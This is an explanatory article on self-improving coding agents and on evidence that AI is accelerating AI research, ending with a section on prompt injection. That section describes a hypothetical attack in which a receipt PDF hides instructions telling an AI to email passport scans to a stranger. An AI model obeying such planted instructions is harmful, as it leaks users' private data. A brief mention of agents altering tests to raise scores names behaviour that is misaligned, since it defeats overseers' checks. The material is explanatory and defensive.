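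Logic sets another limit. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass up some rewrites that would have helped. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either. But engineers adopt changes they can't prove useful all the time, after trying them out. (A Gödel machine can use observations as well. One of its instructions turns the present contents of its memory into a theorem, so a test result could enter a proof. The machine would still need axioms to get from that result to future rewards.)

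Practical systems keep the trying out and drop the proof. Most of them follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, which at first holds a single agent.
2. Have the parent edit a copy of its own code, using records of how it did on earlier tests.
3. Run the edited copy, the child, on a set of tasks with a verifier.
4. Store the child and its score in the archive.
5. Repeat.

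A test result is much weaker evidence than a proof. If an agent passes 25 of 50 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 50}$, or about 7 percentage points, so a child that scores 5 points above its parent may be no better. A score also measures only the agent's current performance, whereas Schmidhuber's inequality accounted for what the program might later become. An archive partly makes up for this, because the search can return to an older agent when a line of edits stops producing improvements.

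A few agents skip these steps and edit themselves as they work. Gödel Agent replaces pieces of its own code while running. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it as the first self-referential framework of this kind to use a language model. Live-SWE-agent changes its tools during a software task, according to Ren and colleagues. The systems with an archive have produced more evidence on whether one edit helps an agent make the next one.

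### Always building on the best agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, used the simplest rule for choosing a parent, which is to take the best agent so far. Their system, SICA, starts with a fairly complete coding agent. It has a command line, sub-agents for particular jobs, and a second model that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent has got stuck. "Best" includes speed and cost as well as accuracy:

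$$U = 0.5\,s + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{t}{300}\right)\right),$$

where $s$ is the score between 0 and 1, $c$ is the cost in dollars per problem and $t$ is the time in seconds. An attempt that runs out of time gets half the value. Suppose one agent scores 50% at $2 and 120 seconds per problem, and another scores 60% at $6 and 240 seconds. The first gets 0.60 and the second 0.45, so the less accurate agent becomes the parent.

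SICA ran for 15 rounds, mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate rose from 17% to 53% in round 14, and the last agent scored 51%. The rise was uneven, with a score of 27% in round 13. At first the agent could change a file only by rewriting the whole file, but it soon gave itself tools that change just the relevant lines. In round 9 it wrote a tool that parses Python code to find where a program defines a name, and the pass rate that round was 47%, up from 27%.

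The 36-point rise is too large to be noise, but it overstates how much better the agent became at fixing bugs. Each problem had a five-minute limit, which probably kept the first agent from doing as well as its model could. Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the early gain came from faster editing and lower cost. The scores also come from the same 50 tasks used to choose the parent agent, so they favour agents that happened to suit those tasks.

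The gain was smaller on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, where the score rose from 65% to 71%. In a separate run on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, SICA hardly improved. One of its models, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on those two tests without any harness, while the starting agent averaged 76%. In many runs, the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini. The researchers suspect that the "reasoning" steps SICA added may have interrupted the model's own reasoning. A better harness helps an agent find and change the right file, but it helps less with a question the model can answer in one go.

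The models, the tests and the formula for $U$ stayed fixed throughout, and the run cost about $7,000. Always building on the leader meant that the first ideas shaped the later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to produce variations on it.

### Giving weaker agents a chance

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets any agent in its archive become a parent. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, use a similar rule in a later system and give the formula. Each agent gets the weight

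$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - \bar{\alpha})}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

where $\alpha$ is its score, $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average of the three best scores in the archive and $n$ is the number of its working children. Say the top three agents score 50%, 45% and 40%, so that $\bar{\alpha}$ is 45%. If the leader already has four children, its weight is about 0.12. If the agent with 40% has none, its weight is about 0.38, and it is three times as likely to become the next parent.

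In a fixed step written by the researchers, a model then reads the parent's code and the record of one of its test tasks, and describes a single general improvement as a bug report. The parent makes this change to its own code, and the resulting child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit files. To save money, the system tests each child on 10 tasks first, then on 50 more if it passes that stage, and tests only the strongest on another 140.

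Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with an agent that had only a command line and a crude editor. After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent passed 50.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20.0%. It could view and replace parts of a file, make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one. They ran a second search on Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages. The pass rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, about two thirds as much. The extra gain on the 50 tasks probably came from fitting the agent to them.

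The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time. Without the archive, the system always edited its latest version and made very little progress on SWE-bench, because one bad edit made all the following ones harder. When the researchers kept the archive but had the original agent make every edit, the children improved at first, then the gains tapered off.

The second comparison is directly relevant to recursive self-improvement because it used the same model and tests and changed only the agent making the edits. The improved agents kept finding useful edits after the original agent had run out of them. This is better evidence of recursive self-improvement than a rising score, which could come from trying more edits with an agent that never gets better at editing.

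The harness that the system wrote for one model also improved results with others. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent passed 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%, so the old harness had evidently limited the better model's performance. With o3-mini, the pass rate rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. Gains also carried over between benchmarks, though unevenly. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score, while the one from the Polyglot search raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

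One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The model, the tests, the rules of the archive and the step that proposes improvements all stayed fixed. The prompt for that step, which *Hyperagents* reprints, includes the hidden tests for the task the model is examining. It also includes an instruction to propose only improvements that would help with any project, but access to the hidden tests is still more help than a coding agent would get in normal use.

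### Judging an agent by its descendants

The winning agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions, created in rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than the versions they were edited from. Later edits to each produced agents that scored higher than all earlier ones. A system that had discarded the two lower-scoring versions would not have found the winning agent.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, starts from this mismatch. The agent with the best score need not have the best descendants, so its designers judge a parent by its clade. A clade in biology is an ancestor together with everything that descends from it. The measure pools the test results of the whole group, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* explains. In its simplest form, it is

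$$\text{clade score} = \frac{\text{tests passed by the agent and all its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by the agent and all its descendants}}.$$

In this invented example, every agent takes 100 tests.

| | Own passes | First descendant | Second descendant | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 of 300, or 0.30 |
| Agent B | 30 | 45 | 50 | 125 of 300, or 0.42 |

A has a higher score of its own than B, but B has the higher clade score. Both of A's descendants do worse than A, while both of B's do better than B.

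The designers also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of the clade measure could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. This makes sense because his inequality also values a rewrite by everything that may follow from it. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so a real system has to estimate it from the few that do. A new agent has no descendants, so its estimate is just its own score, and two unlucky edits can make a good parent look bad. In this system too, the model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

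### Improving without running the tests

Testing takes up much of the time and money in all these systems. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, asked whether an agent could choose its edits by reading code instead. In their system, ELITE, a model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness. ELITE makes each change in a separate copy of the agent. Ordinary scripts check that every copy still compiles and starts up, and that only permitted files have changed. The model then compares the copies and combines the changes it judges compatible into one new version of the agent. This version replaces the parent only if it passes slightly stricter checks.

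In one round, for instance, a copy gained the ability to report a command's exit code, which tells the agent whether the command failed. Another copy could read very long output without timing out, but didn't report exit codes. The combined version did both, and it correctly handled the researchers' two tests, a failing command and one that printed 100,000 lines.

They also ran the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines from the same starting agent, so the three methods can be compared directly. All three used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and each score is the average of three runs. Only the two older methods received test results during the search, and those results came from the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks in the first column.

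| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Test attempts during search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine used fewer test attempts per edit than the Darwin Gödel Machine. The reported rates imply that it made about 59 edits, compared with about 25, on nearly the same number of attempts. It finished in just over a third of the time. Their scores on SWE-bench Pro differ by 1.6 points, which is about as much as either system's score varies between repeated runs.

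Neither of the older methods gained much on the two benchmarks it hadn't used, which seems to contradict the transfer that Zhang, Hu and colleagues found in 2025. Overfitting to the 60 search tasks probably explains only part of this. ELITE didn't use those tasks, yet it also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere, so that benchmark seems to leave more room for a better harness to help. The earlier experiments also started with a weak model and a crude editor, so almost any sensible tool helped on every benchmark. A newer model could already do much better with similarly basic tools.

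The scores in the second row of figures are easy to misread because most of the progress since 2025 came from the models. The starting design, taken from the Darwin Gödel Machine, passed 20.0% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified in 2025 and 64.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two scores come from different selections of tasks, but the new model clearly raised the score more than two weeks of self-modification had.

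ELITE made most of its progress in the first version it accepted. In a run that the researchers examined afterwards, that version scored 81.7% on SWE-bench Pro. Four more accepted versions raised the score to 86.7%, though it dropped twice along the way. Of the seven copies behind the first version, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. Almost any of the proposed changes would therefore have worked about as well, apparently because the model could find the main faults by reading the code. ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, though by less. Running on Claude Opus 5.5, that agent went from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro and gained 6 to 8 points on the other two benchmarks.

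The "evaluation-free" method still uses scripts to confirm that a copy works. When Ren, Rong and colleagues removed these scripts, the average across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. In another variation, they used test scores to pick the best of the seven copies in each round. In a single run, this gave 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, more than ELITE, but only 62.0% on Polyglot. Selecting copies by test score seems to raise scores mostly on the kind of task in the test.

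ELITE's success is surprising because, in the experiments on skills, agents that wrote down advice without testing it gained almost nothing. The results may differ because the tasks require different knowledge. Any good programmer would notice that a command-line tool hides exit codes and know how to fix it. But a skill for flood statistics depends on a fact about hydrology that the model may lack and can't get by rereading its own draft.

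### When the task isn't coding

All the systems so far are tested on editing code and also improve themselves by editing code. They rely on this overlap, because an agent that gets better at the test should also get better at improving itself. Getting better at a task like reading receipts would not help an agent rewrite its own harness.

Here the merger of coding agents with general-purpose agents meets research on self-modification. A general agent could still use a coding agent as a meta agent, which modifies a separate task agent that does the work. But then a better score on receipts doesn't show whether the meta agent is good at its job, and the meta agent never improves. Adding a second meta agent to improve the first leaves the second with the same problem.

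*Hyperagents* combines the task agent and the meta agent in one program, all of which the meta agent can edit. It can rewrite both the task instructions and its own method for finding improvements. *Hyperagents* keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and rule for choosing parents, but removes the fixed step that proposed improvements. At the start, the meta agent's instruction is essentially to modify any part of the code, and the task agent makes a single call to a model.

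Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first confirmed that the more general design still works for coding. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the pass rate rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The system then worked on two other jobs in the same run. One was to predict from a paper's full text whether a machine-learning conference had accepted it, and the other was to write reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. A reward function is a short program that scores the robot's movements while it learns. During the search, the robot had to learn to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a reward function for a different goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on tasks that no agent saw during the search.

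| | Paper decisions, accuracy | Robot rewards, score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with its improvement step rewritten by people for these jobs | 59.0% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Full Hyperagents system | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| Existing solution made by people | 63.0% | 0.348 |

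The starting agent scored 0% on paper decisions, where a coin toss would be right half the time, because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The zeros therefore don't show that the model can't judge papers, and a large part of the rise to 71.0% came from learning how to submit an answer. An agent that failed the first few tasks in either job also didn't get a full trial in the other, so a formatting mistake on papers could hold back the work on robots. This makes it harder to tell how much of the weaker versions' shortfall came from a lack of ability to improve and how much came from never getting the format right.

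The comparison with the customised Darwin Gödel Machine avoids most of that problem, since both systems learned to answer properly. Hyperagents had the higher median on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. It therefore roughly matched the older system without needing people to tailor it to each task. On the robot task, its agents also found a better kind of solution. The obvious reward, for height, teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can. Agents from the customised system often settled for that behaviour, whereas those from Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump.

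In these runs, the meta agent built itself a record-keeping system that logged each generation's scores and checked whether they were rising. It also saved notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, it wrote that generation 55 judged papers most accurately, at 63%, but rejected too many, while generation 64 was more balanced, at 61%. It suggested combining the two. It later noted that generation 66 was accepting 94% of papers after an overcorrection in generation 65.

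### Taking the improver to a new field

To test whether records like these are useful for other jobs, the researchers moved agents from the paper and robot runs to a third job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They chose agents whose descendants had improved most, giving less credit for gains that came many edits later. This selection rule is similar to the clade measure. To isolate the meta agent's skill at improving other agents, they then held it fixed and gave it 50 rounds to produce better task agents. The next table gives the median gain in grading accuracy over five runs.

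| What they moved to the new job | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The task agent only | 10 points |
| The meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. When the researchers moved agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine in the same way, the median gain was zero. So Hyperagents had learned something about improving agents that applied beyond papers and robots. This is stronger evidence than any of the earlier scores that the meta agent had become better at improving agents, because the task was new and the meta agent couldn't change during the test.

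The 62-point gain needs more caution, because part of it probably comes from the ability to notice and fix one fault in the answer format. The starting task agent again scored 0% because of that fault, and the original meta agent, which had almost no instructions, rarely improved on that score in 50 rounds.

In a longer experiment, the meta agent could keep changing. After 200 rounds, agents that began with the transferred code reached 64.0% and those that began from scratch reached 61.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference. A human-designed grader scored 67.0% on the same test. When a transferred meta agent started from that grader, the score rose to 70.0%, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The system could therefore improve a good human design somewhat, as well as repair a deliberately simple agent.

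A run of 100 rounds on tasks involving papers and robots used about 84 million tokens, 33 million for self-modification and the rest for testing. The language model, evaluator, tasks and number of rounds were fixed in all the experiments, and the rule for choosing parents was also fixed in the main ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues prevented the agents from changing these parts partly so that no agent could raise its score by altering the test.

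The researchers say their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, and the 200-round comparison is consistent with that. If each improvement made the next one easier, an agent with a better improver should steadily increase its lead over one that starts from scratch. Instead, the agent that started from scratch had nearly caught up, although the researchers point out that gains become harder to find as scores rise, which would also narrow the gap.

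## Whether self-extending agents speed up AI development

In the experiments described so far, agents improved their harness while the model inside it stayed the same. People who expect agents to speed up AI development usually have in mind a larger loop that runs through a whole company. Agents already write most of the code at leading AI labs. They argue that as coding agents become general-purpose agents, they can also take over the rest of research, such as reading papers, choosing experiments and interpreting results. The labs would then build better models, which would make better agents and speed up the next round.

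The first step is well documented, and the second is partly true. The best evidence for the third dates from November 2026, and most of it isn't public.

### Agents that help to build agents

Claude Code wrote most of Cowork, its version for office work, according to the Anthropic engineers who directed it. A new interface doesn't make the underlying agent better at building the next product, so this example only resembles a self-improvement loop.

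GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that OpenAI said had helped engineer itself, comes closer. OpenAI says the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Engineers also used Codex to adapt the harness to the new model. The time this saved is harder to estimate.

Other researchers can repeat the experiments in which agents edit their own harness, but they see only what a company chooses to publish about how it trains a frontier model. The published figures from inside Anthropic don't separate the effect of saved skills and better harnesses from the effect of better models, so even if agents are speeding up the company, self-extension may contribute little.

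### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company adds that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

One reason is that agents may write longer programs for the same job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, looked at an early 2025 trial in which METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. Among ten developers, finished changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when AI was allowed. Agents also make it easy to produce code that hardly anybody needs. Kwa's colleagues now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of the dependencies between all the tasks in a project.

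Surveys offer another estimate of the gain. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Respondents to a broader survey by METR (2026) gave lower estimates. They thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial, in which developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

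Models are far better now and Anthropic's engineers have had much more practice, so AI is very unlikely to be slowing them down. But people who can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up can certainly be wrong about how much. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for this reason, and for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

### Why faster coding isn't enough

Suppose a research project takes ten days. Six go on writing code, and four go on deciding what to test, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean. An agent makes the coding ten times faster, so the six days shrink to 0.6. The project now takes 4.6 days, and the work as a whole goes about 2.2 times as fast. In general, the speed-up is

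$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s},$$

where $f$ is the share of the work that gets faster and $s$ is how many times faster it gets. Engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that gets faster | Speed-up of that share | Length of a ten-day project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 times | 4.6 days | 2.2 times |
| 60% | 100 times | 4.1 days | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.9 days | 5.3 times |
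| 90% | 100 times | 1.1 days | 9.2 times |

Making a coding agent another ten times faster saves only half a day. General abilities matter because an agent that can also do most of the other work saves much more. But some of the remaining time isn't labour. Even a very capable agent has to wait two days for a two-day training run, unless it can think of a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

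Anthropic has already hit one of these bottlenecks because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A second Claude now reviews each proposed change first. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which still leaves people with plenty to check.

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, and Kwa shows that this can't be quite right. If engineers once spent half their time on code, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, they could at most have doubled their output of code. At Anthropic it rose eightfold. Kwa therefore uses a standard formula from economics, in which extra code is still worth something without more of everything else, but less and less:

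$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

Here $M$ is the growth in code, $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, and $U$ is the factor by which each person's research output rises. Allowing for longer programs and for agents helping less with the most important code lowers the result to about 2.

Research also needs computing power to test ideas. Kwa borrows an estimate that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, and on that basis researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up the company's progress by $2.8^{0.55}$, or about 1.8 times. To double the pace, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. (Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the half share for coding is only what most people Kwa asked thought reasonable.)

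### Whether agents can choose the experiments

Agents do best at research when somebody has set a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The starting program had a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against expecting similar speedups in real training.

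In another experiment, Anthropic's agents designed their own research into how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was how much of the gap they closed between a weak supervisor's results and the best possible results. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring.

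*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments more directly, using eight open-ended problems from AI research. The model under test decides what to try, and a separate coding agent carries out the experiments and reports the results. Every model gets the same coding agent, so being better at programming gives a model no advantage. The process repeats until the model has used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours have passed.

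The score is a "compute multiplier". A model that matches the human expert's result with half the experimental computing gets a score of 2. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human attempt. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems.

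Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores still double about every 14.6 months. The two trends can differ because results usually improve slowly toward the end of a long series of experiments, so a slightly better choice early on can save a lot of computing, which is valuable to a company that is short of chips. But the three-month figure does not measure how quickly models are learning to make discoveries.

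In TasteVal, the model is also given its problem instead of choosing one. Models still seem worse than people at deciding which problem to work on and how to approach it. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 picks it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

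In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had six models read the literature up to 2025 and propose what to research next, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people on the broad direction of research but fell far behind on specific methods. The test is slightly unfair because it would count an excellent idea that nobody published as a miss.

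Anthropic has evidence that points the other way. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, and asked Claude models to suggest a next step, showing them only what had happened before. Another Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. The 64% is easy to misread, because it covers only cases where the researcher had gone wrong. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Claude can often catch a mistake, which is useful, but the researchers probably shouldn't let it direct their work yet.

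### What METR found at Anthropic

Estimates like Kwa's infer how much faster progress should be from what people produce. METR has since looked at progress itself. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

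The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark results into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

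The unreleased models make it hard to maintain that AI progress has continued at much the same pace as before, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos. Someone who looked only at released models could have seen that pattern, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and so could easily have missed the change.

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented these models without help from agents. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.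 It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration under way now. If both of METR's central figures are right, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the lower figure of 1.4 is right and the 80% still holds, AI makes it only about 1.3 times as fast.

METR did not find AI improving itself without people. Agents can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training on their own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is unsure how far the result applies to messier work, and the same doubt applies to the parts of research that have no test.

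Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities. METR's estimate deserves more weight than a poll of staff, but less than a measurement that other researchers could repeat.

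### Whether the gains build on each other

If models are improving twice as fast, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and growth in computing power hasn't sped up. If it accounts for half of progress and better algorithms account for the other half, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2$. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, researchers need to be $3^2 = 9$ times as productive.

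Cotra gives a range of about 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 because the easiest discoveries are made first and later ones take more work. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. These numbers are much higher than the 2.8 that Kwa calculated in July. Models have improved since then, but much of the difference comes from the starting point. Starting from 1.4 instead of 2, the steps in this example imply that researchers are about 3.2 times as productive.

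A productive workforce of agents doesn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. If one improvement adds 20% of the original research speed, the improvement it leads to adds 10%, the next adds 5%, and the gains keep halving, the total gain never exceeds 40%, even though AI is improving AI at every step. Progress keeps accelerating only if each gain leads to one at least as large.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages to see where it might weaken. Better models have to provide more research labour, the labour has to produce more research, and the research has to produce better models. Davidson finds the assessment most persuasive on the first stage, because a moderate improvement in models seems to have added a lot of labour.

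Computing power could become the limit in the second stage. Some economists have argued that extra labour is almost useless without more chips to run experiments on. Davidson thinks a doubling of the pace rules out the strong form of this view, since only labour had accelerated. The limit could still appear later. A thousand agents with good ideas would have to wait for the same chips, and some algorithms may show their advantages only in very large training runs, which many small runs can't replace. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

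Davidson changed position only slightly on the third stage, which is affected by diminishing returns. Some recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which turned out to be unusually productive, and a company can't count on finding another method like that each year. Davidson concludes that an accelerating loop has become more likely but "could go either way".

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is more confident. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

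Its main evidence was METR's estimate for one company, so the forecast and the assessment shouldn't count as separate reasons to expect rapid acceleration. But informed forecasters had recently been too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Even Davidson, who doubts that the loop is certain to accelerate, expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

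### What the companies' safety policies say

AI companies have written thresholds for this kind of acceleration into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set its "high" threshold at a model that helps as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Its "critical" threshold was full automation of AI research, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had a level for AI that substantially speeds up AI development compared with historical rates.

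As Cotra summarises it, the threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. The first condition holds if Anthropic either observes that pace or expects it.

In April 2026, Anthropic publicly described the acceleration from AI as well short of a doubling. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research a lot, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the August report. Its central estimate there was just under two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor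 of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company said it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models, not on what it had observed with current ones.

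Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. Part of the disagreement may come from the different baselines each side uses. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI was much help. If Anthropic had an unusually productive stretch in its early years, it could have doubled its recent average without doubling its fastest earlier pace. Because the company uses expected rather than observed progress, it is also unclear how much of the acceleration it would attribute to the agents it uses today.

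## What a merged agent can reach, and how it can be misled

Claude Cowork started with working on folders of files. Anthropic added scheduled tasks in February 2026 and control of the mouse and keyboard in March. In July it let Claude send email through Microsoft 365 if an administrator allows it, and in November it let American subscribers link their bank accounts so that Claude can answer questions about their spending. Each addition is useful, but together they mean that one agent can have private files, an outgoing mailbox, the open web and a command line, while also reading text written by strangers.

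### Instructions hidden in the material

Suppose one of the 60 receipts comes from a dishonest shop. The PDF contains instructions, invisible to a person, for any AI that reads it to find passport scans on the computer and email them to a certain address. The agent's script extracts all the text, and the harness adds it to the same prompt as the user's request. If the model follows the instructions, the shop's prompt injection has succeeded. A prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads while doing something else.

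Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that these attacks work because a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules, but the victim of a prompt injection is usually the user.

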